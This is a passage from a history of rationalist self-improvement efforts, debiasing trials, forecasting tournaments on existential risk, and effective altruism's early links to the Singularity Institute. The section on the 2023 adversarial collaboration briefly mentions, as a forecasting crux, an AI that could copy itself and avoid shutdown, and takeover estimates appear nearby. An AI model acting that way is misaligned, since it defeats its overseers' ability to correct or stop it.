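The study's biggest weakness is that it had no control group. CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and keep them away for a year, which Keys thought too expensive. People in their twenties change a good deal in a year anyway. The share of participants with a romantic partner rose from 58% to 67%, for instance, but nobody knows how much of that rise would have happened without CFAR. Keys reasonably countered that happiness and emotional stability don't normally rise during a person's twenties, and that people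 who waited longer before the second survey had not improved more, as they would have if they were steadily improving for other reasons. He also asked five colleagues whether people tend to arrive at a high or low point in their lives, since those who come at a low point would probably recover anyway. Their answers averaged 0.4 on a scale from −10 to 10, and all five stressed that they were guessing.

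The missing 31% probably matter less. If none of them had changed, the true effects would be 69% of the reported ones, and the largest would fall from 0.45 to about 0.31. Keys followed up with people from the last two workshops until 42 of 48 had answered, and found the same average improvement.

The results on bias are the most relevant to CFAR's claim to draw on Kahneman and Tversky, but they are the weakest part of the study. Keys tested calibration, anchoring, framing and the question about Anne. To stop people from remembering their answers, he gave each question to half of the participants before the workshop and the other half afterwards, so the groups were small. He detected no significant miscalibration, anchoring or framing effect in the sample, which left no measured bias for the workshop to reduce. On the question about Anne, 34% answered correctly before the workshop and 43%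 afterwards. With roughly 60 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 26.

CFAR therefore had some evidence that people felt and worked better after its workshops, but almost none about whether they reasoned better. In 2012 it had also tried to score people's reasoning in interviews, but the scoring was too unreliable to use. Keys wrote that the follow-up study had not focused on the accuracy of people's beliefs.

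### From measuring judgment to measuring careers

In May 2016, CFAR surveyed its former participants about their work. According to the LessWrong post *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, staff read each person's answers and judged whether their career was likely to do a lot of good, whether it was substantially better than their previous one, and whether CFAR had played a significant part in the change. They decided that 18% met all three conditions. CFAR (2017) acknowledged that it was hard to guess what these people would have done otherwise.

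By then CFAR had decided to focus on people working on AI risk, and its new measure suited that purpose. But it would count a participant who took an important job for a bad reason, and miss one who became better calibrated but stayed in the same job. It also relied on people's memories of what had influenced them and on CFAR's opinion of which careers were valuable.

In *Comment reply*, posted in 2022, Salamon wrote that CFAR, her own organisation, had got less far than one might have hoped towards an art of rationality that helps with hard problems such as AI risk. She suspected that it had run into the same obstacles as many earlier self-help and human-potential movements. Alexander had warned in 2009 that promises of extraordinary success made LessWrong sound like a self-help cult.

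Ozy Brennan, another long-standing member, reached a related conclusion in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in *Asterisk* magazine in 2025. Brennan interviewed people who had been in several of the small, troubled groups that grew up around the community. Brennan argued that the Sequences had implicitly promised readers an art of thinking that would make them successful and important to humanity's future, and that readers who hoped for this art and didn't find it were more likely to follow somebody who claimed to have it. CFAR began offering a revised programme of workshops in 2025.

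### Trials by psychologists

Meanwhile, psychologists were running the kind of trial that CFAR had found too difficult. The best known appeared in *Debiasing Decisions*, a 2015 paper by Carey Morewedge and colleagues. American intelligence agencies had funded the work to help analysts make fewer mistakes. Participants either watched an instructional video or played a computer game that led them to make biased judgments, then gave them feedback and practice. One experiment dealt with the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character rather than their situation, the belief that you are less biased than others, and confirmation bias. The other dealt with anchoring, representativeness and the assumption that other people think as you do.

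A single session with a game reduced bias scores by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% when participants were tested again at least two months later. A video reduced them by at least 19% both times. Participants also improved on types of problems that the training hadn't covered. This is better evidence than CFAR's that training can reduce bias, because the researchers measured participants' answers to problems rather than their opinions of themselves.

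But everybody in the experiments knew that they were taking a test of bias. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested students who didn't know this. About 290 graduate business students took the training at different points in their term and also solved a business case about whether to enter a car in a race. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and the tempting answer relied on looking only at evidence that supported it. Students who had already taken the training were noticeably less likely to choose that answer than those who hadn't yet taken it.

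That is encouraging, although it concerns a single decision in a classroom. Hans Korteling and colleagues reviewed the research in 2021 and found only about a dozen adequate studies of whether training lasts, and hardly anything on whether it carries over to other situations. They concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that training substantially improves real-life decisions.

### Kahneman's doubts

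Kahneman had long been pessimistic about such training. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he called fast, intuitive thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. He wrote that "System 1 is not readily educable", and offered himself as an example. After four decades of research, his intuitions were "just as prone to overconfidence, extreme predictions, and the planning fallacy" as before. He had improved only at recognising situations in which mistakes are likely, and he found this easier when the mistakes were other people's.

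Kahneman wrote this four years before Morewedge's trial, which counts against the strongest reading of his claim. A game lasting about an hour can evidently change how people answer questions about anchoring. But Kahneman was talking about what comes to mind unprompted in ordinary life, which most of the trials don't measure. Someone can know the right answer when a problem looks like a textbook example and still get it wrong on a busy day. Alexander's informal record of his own decisions pointed the same way as Kahneman's testimony.

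Kahneman had more faith in organisations than in individuals, because organisations think more slowly and can impose procedures such as checklists. He recommended Klein's premortem for this reason. CFAR taught a version of the exercise to individuals, who have to remember to use it themselves because their colleagues won't require it.

### The replication crisis

From about 2011, psychologists found that many published findings disappeared when other laboratories repeated the experiments. The cause was often small samples combined with flexible analysis. Researchers who measure many things in a few people and report whatever turns out significant will publish many chance results. This was a serious problem for the rationalist movement, which had built much of its teaching on retold experiments.

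The worst failures were in social priming, the idea that incidental cues strongly influence behaviour. In a famous 1996 experiment, John Bargh and his colleagues had students unscramble sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "Florida". The students then walked more slowly down a corridor. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with 120 people and infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found no effect. In a second experiment, the slowing appeared only when the experimenters expected it.

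Kahneman had devoted a chapter of his book to such research, telling readers that "disbelief is not an option". In September 2012 he wrote to researchers in the field that he saw "a train wreck looming" and urged them to check one another's results. In February 2017, after Ulrich Schimmack and two colleagues calculated how weak the evidence in his chapter was, Kahneman replied under their blog post that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies". He found this especially embarrassing because his first paper with Tversky, in 1971, had been about researchers who trust small samples too much.

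The Sequences were less exposed. Yudkowsky's essay on priming begins with the finding that people recognise "drink" more quickly after seeing the word "water", a different and much sturdier effect, and then moves on to anchoring. Ego depletion, the theory that willpower runs down with use, was popular on LessWrong and also featured in Kahneman's book. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested it on more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. Yudkowsky's warning about sophisticated arguers also lost some support. He had relied on Taber and Lodge's finding that balanced arguments push people further apart. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later found in large experiments that people usually move a little towards the evidence, even when they dislike it.

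Kahneman and Tversky's own findings did much better. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. The only two that failed outright were social priming effects. All four anchoring questions replicated, with larger effects than the originals. These questions gave people a true fact before they guessed, for instance that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York before they guessed the distance. It isn't obviously irrational to guess close to a number given as fact, and the evidence for anchoring on plainly irrelevant numbers, like those from the wheel of fortune, is more mixed.

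The conjunction effect has also held up, in that experimenters can still produce it easily, including with bets instead of questions about probability. The share of people who make the error depends heavily on the conditions. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin repeated the Linda problem in 2010 and found far fewer errors when they paid a little for correct answers, and fewer still when people could discuss the problem in groups of two or three. That supports Kahneman's preference for improving procedures over improving individuals.

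Rationalists were discussing the weaknesses of psychology before most psychologists were. In December 2009 a LessWrong member, Allan Crossman, called parapsychology a control group for science. If telepathy doesn't exist, the positive results that parapsychologists publish show how many such results ordinary scientific methods can produce when there is no real effect. Alexander developed the argument in *The Control Group Is Out of Control* in 2014. These essays made readers more suspicious of single studies. Keys was similarly cautious in 2015, when he warned that CFAR's 2012 randomised trial had used a small sample and many measures, so its positive results needed replication.

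He had not yet published that trial in full. When the follow-up study appeared on LessWrong, a reader who had been in the trial's control group complained that the missing results made him trust the new ones less. Keys explained that CFAR had thought the trial too small to be informative, and agreed that leaving it unpublished had been a mistake.

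## Forecasting tournaments as a second link to judgment research, 2010 to 2026

While CFAR was studying whether its workshops improved judgment, Jason Matheny was funding psychologists to measure judgment on a much larger scale. Matheny had worked at FHI, and in 2007 he published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. He then joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American intelligence agencies and also paid for Morewedge's debiasing games. He said in Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023) that his interest in forecasting came from *Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. His concern about extinction therefore came before the tournaments he funded.

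### Tetlock, Mellers and Kahneman

Tetlock began this research at Berkeley in 1984, when American experts disagreed bitterly about the Soviet Union. Hardly anyone foresaw Gorbachev's reforms, but afterwards liberals and conservatives could both explain them. Tetlock decided to collect experts' predictions before events happened. When his experts said they were 85% confident, they were right about 65% to 70% of the time. He recalled in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that when he described the project to Kahneman in 1988, Kahneman said the average expert would have trouble beating an attentive reader of the *New York Times*. Tetlock thought the data more or less supported this.

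In 2001 Barbara Mellers, who later led the tournament team with Tetlock, published a paper on the Linda problem with Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, Gigerenzer's collaborator. Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about whether asking for numbers of people removes the conjunction fallacy, so they agreed on experiments in advance and Mellers acted as arbiter. Kahneman called this an adversarial collaboration. The experiments did not settle the argument, but Tetlock's colleagues used the same format for AI risk in 2023.

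Hanson and Finney were discussing Tetlock's work in 2005 and 2006, so the future rationalists knew about it early. But Tetlock had begun that work two decades before the Sequences and did not draw on them.

### The tournament and the Brier score

IARPA's tournament began in 2011, with five research teams competing to produce the most accurate probabilities. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, it covered 500 questions and more than a million forecasts over four years. One question was whether the president of Tunisia would flee into exile within six months. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) notes that, unlike most research on judgment, the tournament aimed to find out how well people could do rather than how well they typically do.

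The organisers used the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Suppose you say there is a 90% chance that a president will still be in office in June and a 60% chance that the euro will fall below $1.20. The president stays and the euro doesn't fall. Count an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0, square the distance between each forecast and the outcome, and take the average:

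$$\frac{(0.9-1)^2 + (0.6-0)^2}{2} = \frac{0.01+0.36}{2} = 0.185$$

Lower scores are better. Somebody who says 50% every time gets 0.25, so you did a little better than that. (The tournament's version also added the squared error for the "no" answer, which doubles everything.)

Lower Brier scores are better, and you get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability you believe. If you believe an event is 70% likely and say so, you should expect a score of $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. If you exaggerate and say 100%, you should expect 0.30. Hanson's betting markets also penalise exaggeration, but a Brier score doesn't require anyone to trade.

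Forecasting tournaments also avoid much of the old argument about what counts as an error. Some people told Tetlock that nobody can put probabilities on unique events, and von Mises had argued much the same. A single outcome can't show that a forecast of 70% was wrong, but if someone makes hundreds of such forecasts, anyone can check whether about 70% of the events happened.

### What made forecasters more accurate

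Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, easily won IARPA's forecasting tournament. The company that grew out of the project says, on a page copied by the Longterm Wiki, that the team beat the control group by more than 50%. It also says that IARPA ended the competition early and kept only this team for the last two years.

Part of the success came from choosing the right people. The best forecasters did well on tests of abstract reasoning, treated their beliefs as hypotheses, and distinguished a 55% chance from a 45% one. The team called the top 2% each year "superforecasters". They kept doing well in later years, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) notes, so they weren't just lucky.

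Training also helped. Welton Chang, Mellers, Tetlock and a colleague reported in 2016 that a lesson of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group, in each of the four years. Among other things, the lesson taught people to start from base rates. This is much stronger evidence than CFAR had, because the researchers compared trained and untrained people and scored both against real events. However, the improvement was modest, and the forecasters knew they were being scored.

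Teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year, according to *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's 2015 book with Dan Gardner. Tetlock said at EA Global that members of the best teams could disagree without making each other defensive, and could summarise a colleague's view as well as the colleague could.

The last improvement came from combining forecasts. Matheny described a judgment as the truth plus random error plus systematic bias. Averaging many judgments cancels much of the random error, and some of the bias too if people rely on different information. The team's statisticians gave more weight to recent forecasts and better forecasters, then often moved the average closer to 0 or 1.

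Bayes' theorem explains that last step. If five advisers each think there is a 70% chance that Osama bin Laden is in a certain house, and they all read the same report, the answer should stay at 70%. But if each started at 50% and has separate evidence, perhaps a satellite photograph or an intercepted call, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. Together they give $(7/3)^5 \approx 69$ to 1, or almost 99%. In Tetlock's example, the adjustment turned 70% into about 85%, roughly what two fully independent advisers would justify. He admitted that the method occasionally "did crash and burn".

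Matheny found it harder to change how the agencies worked. Thousands of analysts used an internal forecasting site during the 2010s, but as of 2023 he knew of no similar site in the agencies. He mentioned Hanson's cynical explanation that leaders care more about protecting their status than about accuracy.

### From geopolitics to AI

These methods reached people worried about AI by several routes. In 2015, the physicist Anthony Aguirre helped start the forecasting site Metaculus. He had already co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI and other large risks. Metaculus users make public predictions about AI and other subjects, and the site keeps their scores. Scott Alexander's readers helped pay for another site, Manifold, where people bet play money.

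Open Philanthropy, a large funder that had by then made AI a priority, supported forecasting research and did some itself. In 2020 its researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when somebody could afford the computing power to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her median estimate was 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later. Eli Lifland, a successful competitor on forecasting sites, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) records that he and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo pushed back their dates for human-level AI during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, but these revisions don't show that either the earlier or the later dates were right.

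Academic forecasting research also reached the safety organisations directly. FHI published *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock helped to found, worked with METR on *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI could do AI research.

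### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger and his co-authors had argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to forecasting extinction, because the outcomes are rare and feedback comes too late. In June 2022 Tetlock's group tried a different design with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease, climate or extinction risks in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they considered another team's arguments.

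Brier scores for forecasts about 2100 can't be calculated yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts and for writing persuasive explanations. As Alexander explained in *The Extinction Tournament*, they hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree.

They did not agree. These were the median forecasts for 2100, with only the AI experts counted in the last two rows:

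| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive, from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, because of AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive, because of AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that few tournament participants changed their minds after four months of discussion, even though they were offered money for persuading others. They thought this would be strange if participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence, but made more sense if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, and were freer to do so because nobody would ever check their long-range forecasts. The participants most worried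 about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The experts weren't a random sample of their professions. The organisers had advertised on the EA Forum, in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. Readers discussing FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of the experts had been to an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out. The gap between the groups may therefore reflect who took part as much as expertise.

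Estimates of such small probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in percentages gave a median chance of extinction of 5%, while those who answered in odds, after seeing examples of rare events, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. Yudkowsky had noted in 2006 that nobody had tested how people think about existential risks. The survey was such a test, and its results showed a very large framing or anchoring effect. The effect was probably smaller among the tournament participants, who had thought harder about the subject than the public had, but nobody measured it.

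Even the superforecasters' answers were hard to reconcile. When researchers put the superforecasters' predictions about computing costs and spending into Cotra's model, it gave about a 35% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2070. When asked directly, with a definition based on economic growth, the median superforecaster said 3.75%. The superforecasters didn't have to accept Cotra's model, but the difference shows how much a forecast depends on the method used to reach it.

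### Why the two sides disagreed

Some participants complained that the tournament had too many questions and too little real conversation. FRI therefore ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, funded by Open Philanthropy. It chose 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy's staff and others in effective altruism had recommended the worried participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

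According to FRI's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several of those who became less worried attributed this to the public's reaction to GPT-4 rather than to the sceptics.

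Participants also looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their minds, much as in CFAR's double crux. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. FRI calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points only to about 21.5.

The two sides started from different comparisons. The sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group observed that when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on a continent, many of its large mammals died out. Both sides could claim to follow Kahneman and Tversky's recommendation to forecast from similar past cases, but their method has no rule for deciding which cases are similar. The worried group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide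 to the future.

Skilled forecasters also disagree about the risk from AI. In 2022 Samotsvety, a team with an excellent record on forecasting sites and close ties to effective altruism, put the chance of a hostile AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 2.13%. The difference between these outcomes is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Both groups used base rates, numerical probabilities and frequent revision, so these methods alone don't make people worry about AI. Time spent on the arguments may matter, and so may the views of peers. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds.

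### Checking the forecasts

By 2025, FRI could score 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and AI experts had both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. FRI reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that, across this and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

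This supports the worried experts less than it may seem to. Experts on climate technology had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were further from the truth. They predicted that clean hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all the questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a forecast that nothing would change. Most importantly, people who did better on these questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction.

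AI models have since caught up with the superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reported that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 on FRI's standard test, behind the superforecasters' 0.081. In 2026 FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that one system ranked above superforecasters even on questions from prediction markets, which often concern unusual events.

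The superforecasters' view of AI progress has changed too. FRI surveyed a new panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 and published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June. FRI asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median member of each group gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. If it happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

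Forecasters can agree about when AI will reach a given level of ability and still disagree about how dangerous it will be. In the 2023 project, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by then differed by a factor of more than 150.

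## The meeting with effective altruism, 2006 to 2017

Effective altruists funded some of this forecasting research and recommended many of the worried participants. Their movement, though, began with questions about poverty and charity, which its founders had reached without LessWrong.

### Singer, GiveWell and Ord

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer asked what people in rich countries owed to the millions of refugees who had fled East Bengal. He argued that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though it will ruin their clothes, because we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. This principle makes no exception for victims who are far away, or for cases in which other people could help instead. It therefore implies that people ought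 to donate if their money would save a refugee's life and giving it would cost them only a luxury.

Many critics have objected that Singer's principle is too demanding, because after the first child there is always another to save. Singer also offered a weaker principle, which requires us to give up only things with no moral significance, but even that would rule out a lot of ordinary spending. The argument also has a practical gap, because the passer-by can see the child and knows what to do, whereas a donor has to trust a charity.

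In 2006, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked at a hedge fund, looked for good charities with some colleagues and found that few could say what their work achieved. The next year they founded GiveWell, which recommends charities that have strong evidence behind them, do a lot of good for what they cost, and can use more money. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalled that at the time he considered anybody's unaided reasoning extremely unreliable. He thought people got things right mainly by trying something, seeing what happened and adjusting. Most charities had little feedback of this kind, and he hoped GiveWell would provide some.

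The philosopher Toby Ord and William MacAskill, a graduate student, founded Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Ord's best-known argument about which charities are effective is in his 2013 paper "The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health", where he compares two ways to spend money on blindness. Training a guide dog and its owner costs about $40,000. By the estimate Ord used, an operation to prevent blindness from trachoma, an eye infection, costs less than $20, so the same money would pay for more than 2,000 operations.

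He then compared published estimates for 108 health programmes in poor countries. The worst produced 0.02 years of healthy life for every $1,000, and the best produced 300, or 15,000 times as much. Moving money from the median programme to the best would do about 60 times as much good. Sandberg, summarising the paper in his history of FHI, says that funders who don't set priorities could easily lose 99% of the benefits they might have achieved.

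The weakness of this argument is that the estimates can be far off. In 2011, GiveWell checked a very favourable figure for treating intestinal worms, from the same international project that Ord relied on, and found spreadsheet errors that had made the treatment look almost 100 times too cheap. Anyone who picks the top programme from a long list will also tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. The true range is therefore probably narrower than 15,000 to 1, but Ord's conclusion would hold even if it were much narrower. If the best programme is only ten times as good as a typical one, switching to it still does more good than doubling the donation.

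Singer and Ord based these arguments on moral philosophy and health economics and did not need the psychology of judgment. GiveWell's founders brought the habits of investment analysts.

### Where the groups met

Karnofsky met rationalists in the year he founded GiveWell. Two of them, Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, introduced him to Yudkowsky's views on AI and to "Astronomical Waste", a short 2003 paper by Bostrom. Bostrom observed that the number of future lives could be enormous if humanity eventually settles other star systems. He argued that somebody who wants the greatest total happiness should therefore care more about preventing extinction than about settling those systems quickly. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a small fraction of the possible happiness, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk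 by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Singer had argued that distance in space makes no moral difference, and Bostrom treated distance in time the same way. Karnofsky tried such arguments on his friends, who generally thought they "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". He nevertheless enjoyed Overcoming Bias and liked its bloggers' attempts to say exactly why they believed things.

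Ord provided a more lasting connection. In 2010 he published a paper with Sandberg and another colleague about estimates of very small risks, such as the chance that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth. They pointed out that the chance of a mistake in a safety argument may be far larger than the risk the argument estimates. Yudkowsky had given a similar warning about million-to-one estimates. Ord later became a researcher at FHI. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which he and MacAskill helped to found, also ran a joint project with FHI on how governments should set priorities.

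Meanwhile, LessWrong members were writing about charity. In 2009 Yudkowsky advised readers to separate donations that make them feel good from those meant to do the most good. A 2010 article argued for giving generously and effectively, and late that year the site held a contest with a $100 prize for the best article on efficient charity. Scott Alexander entered an essay that compared choosing a charity to packing for an Arctic expedition on a tight budget, where buying a coat leaves less money for food.

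MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours in 2011 to advise people on how to do good through their careers. The name refers to the approximate number of working hours in a career. It and Giving What We Can became full-time organisations in 2012. By then Karnofsky had attended a Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, as an interested outsider. The Effective Altruism Summit, held in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013, brought the groups together under one name. In a *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that most of what he knew about Karnofsky's opinions on the subject came from the 2013 summit. In 2015, effective altruists met at Google's headquarters, where Bostrom and Elon Musk joined a panel on the dangers of AI.

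According to Sandberg, effective altruists and FHI influenced each other. Effective altruists took up FHI's interest in existential risk and in how present actions affect the distant future, and FHI's researchers began choosing topics where their work would add most to what others would do anyway.

FHI's influence on effective altruism is easy to confirm, since Bostrom was writing about extinction in 2002, while the founders of GiveWell and Giving What We Can started with global poverty. Effective altruism's influence on FHI is harder to establish. FHI's staff were already arguing about priorities in 2006, before effective altruism had a name, so the movement probably strengthened a habit they already had. Ord belonged to both groups, so it is hard to say where some of the ideas began.

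### The birds

Effective altruists have borrowed scope insensitivity, the tendency to value a large benefit hardly more than a small one, more than any other finding from research on judgment. Their usual example is the study of oil ponds that Yudkowsky cited in 2006. William Desvousges and colleagues conducted it in the early 1990s with funding from Exxon. Economists working for the authorities used surveys to put a price on the damage from Exxon's 1989 tanker spill off Alaska, so the company had an interest in showing that such surveys were unreliable.

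The researchers questioned about 1,200 people in shopping malls in Atlanta. They explained that migrating waterfowl were dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil, and asked how much each person's household would pay for nets over the ponds to save them. Separate groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average offer was $80 for 2,000 birds and only $88 for 200,000, so the amount per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

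Kahneman proposed that people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and answer according to how strongly they feel about it. The number of birds hardly changes the picture. This resembles representativeness, with one typical bird standing in for all of them.

Other economists thought the survey was at fault. It also described the share of the bird population at stake as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%". The share was small in every version, so people who focused on those phrases could reasonably give similar answers. Shoppers in a hurry may also have named the sum they usually give to a good cause. In a 1997 review, Richard Carson found that people offered more for larger benefits in most studies that tested this, though rarely in proportion.

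Each person in Atlanta saw only one number, so nobody contradicted himself, as Gigerenzer had said of the people who estimated how many women like Linda were bank tellers. The comparison between groups still shows that the number had little effect, but not that people would defend their answers if they saw all three numbers together. Overall, the evidence supports a weaker claim than the famous figures suggest, namely that concern usually grows with the size of a problem, but much more slowly.

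In May 2007, Yudkowsky turned the finding into advice about giving in his Overcoming Bias essay "Scope Insensitivity". He wrote that anyone who wanted to be "an effective altruist" had to think with the part of the brain that handles zeroes on paper, and not only the part that pities the bird. He used the phrase four years before the movement adopted it as a name. In "On Caring" (2014), Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director the following year, worked through the same example. He decided that cleaning one oil-covered bird in front of him was worth a few dollars or a few minutes, then multiplied by the number of birds and got more than he could ever give. Because his feelings could not grow in proportion to the number of birds, he concluded that he should act on the calculation.

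The study only partly supports this argument, because the multiplication still needs an ethical premise, as it did when Yudkowsky applied the finding to human deaths. People who already accept Singer's principle will probably grant that premise, at least for human lives, and for them the psychology explains why they had not been acting on their own values.

### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

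By 2010, donors had asked GiveWell several times about the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and deserved serious discussion, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. All he knew of the subject came from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and talking to Vassar, then the Institute's president.

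Nick Beckstead, then a philosophy student, challenged him in the comments by comparing existential risk to voting. In some American states, one vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet voting can be worthwhile because the result affects so many people. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million lives on average, counting only people already alive. A 1 in 10 million chance of achieving that would therefore be worth seven lives. Beckstead thought a lifetime of careful donations could do at least this much.

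Karnofsky said he would happily pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. He objected to cases in which he had no idea of the probability and only a story about huge stakes. Yudkowsky had named this problem Pascal's Mugging. In his example, a stranger threatens to harm a vast number of people unless you hand over five dollars, and you can't be certain that he is lying.

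In 2011 Karnofsky used Bayes' theorem to explain why such claims should carry little weight. Suppose that the value of most projects lies close to zero, with a typical spread of $\sigma_p$, and that somebody estimates one project's value as $x$, with a typical error of $\sigma_e$. If both follow a bell curve, the best revised estimate is

$$x \times \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

If $\sigma_p$ is 1, a careful estimate of 2 with an error of 1 becomes 1, while a wild estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 becomes about 0.001, so the modest project ranks far higher. This is a good reason not to take the largest number at face value. However, the bell curve gives extraordinary projects almost no chance from the start. Ord's figures suggest that the value of projects varies far more unevenly, and if so, a large estimate deserves more credit than the formula gives it.

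### The objections of 2012

In May 2012 Karnofsky set out his full objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He posted it on LessWrong rather than GiveWell's blog because he thought everyone interested would see it there.

His first objection was that the Institute's plan would be extremely dangerous even if it went well. If the Institute built a superintelligence with a "Friendly" goal, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the proof that it was safe, he still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because the plan would rely on an untested theory. Cryptographers regularly prove that a system is secure and then discover that the proof, or its definition of security, was wrong.

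Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out which route scores best and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the best action itself. He wrote that almost all existing software could run as a tool, and that a very intelligent tool could help people solve the safety problem before anybody built an agent.

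Next, he argued that the Institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen. Its theory would matter only if AI made a sudden jump to general intelligence, and if the difference between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals still made sense by then. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that this distinction would be irrelevant. He compared working on it so early to designing Facebook before the internet. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about Kurzweil's book in 2006.

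Karnofsky then complained that the organisation had few impressive endorsements, set itself no demanding tests, and spent more time on LessWrong and rationality training than on AI. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of its budget for the year. He was particularly bothered that its supporters seemed to think themselves unusually rational. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little, but he thought they proved nothing about their author's rationality, just as somebody can write sensible essays about basketball without being any good at it. As evidence, he wanted to see successful businesses, prizes or clear innovations.

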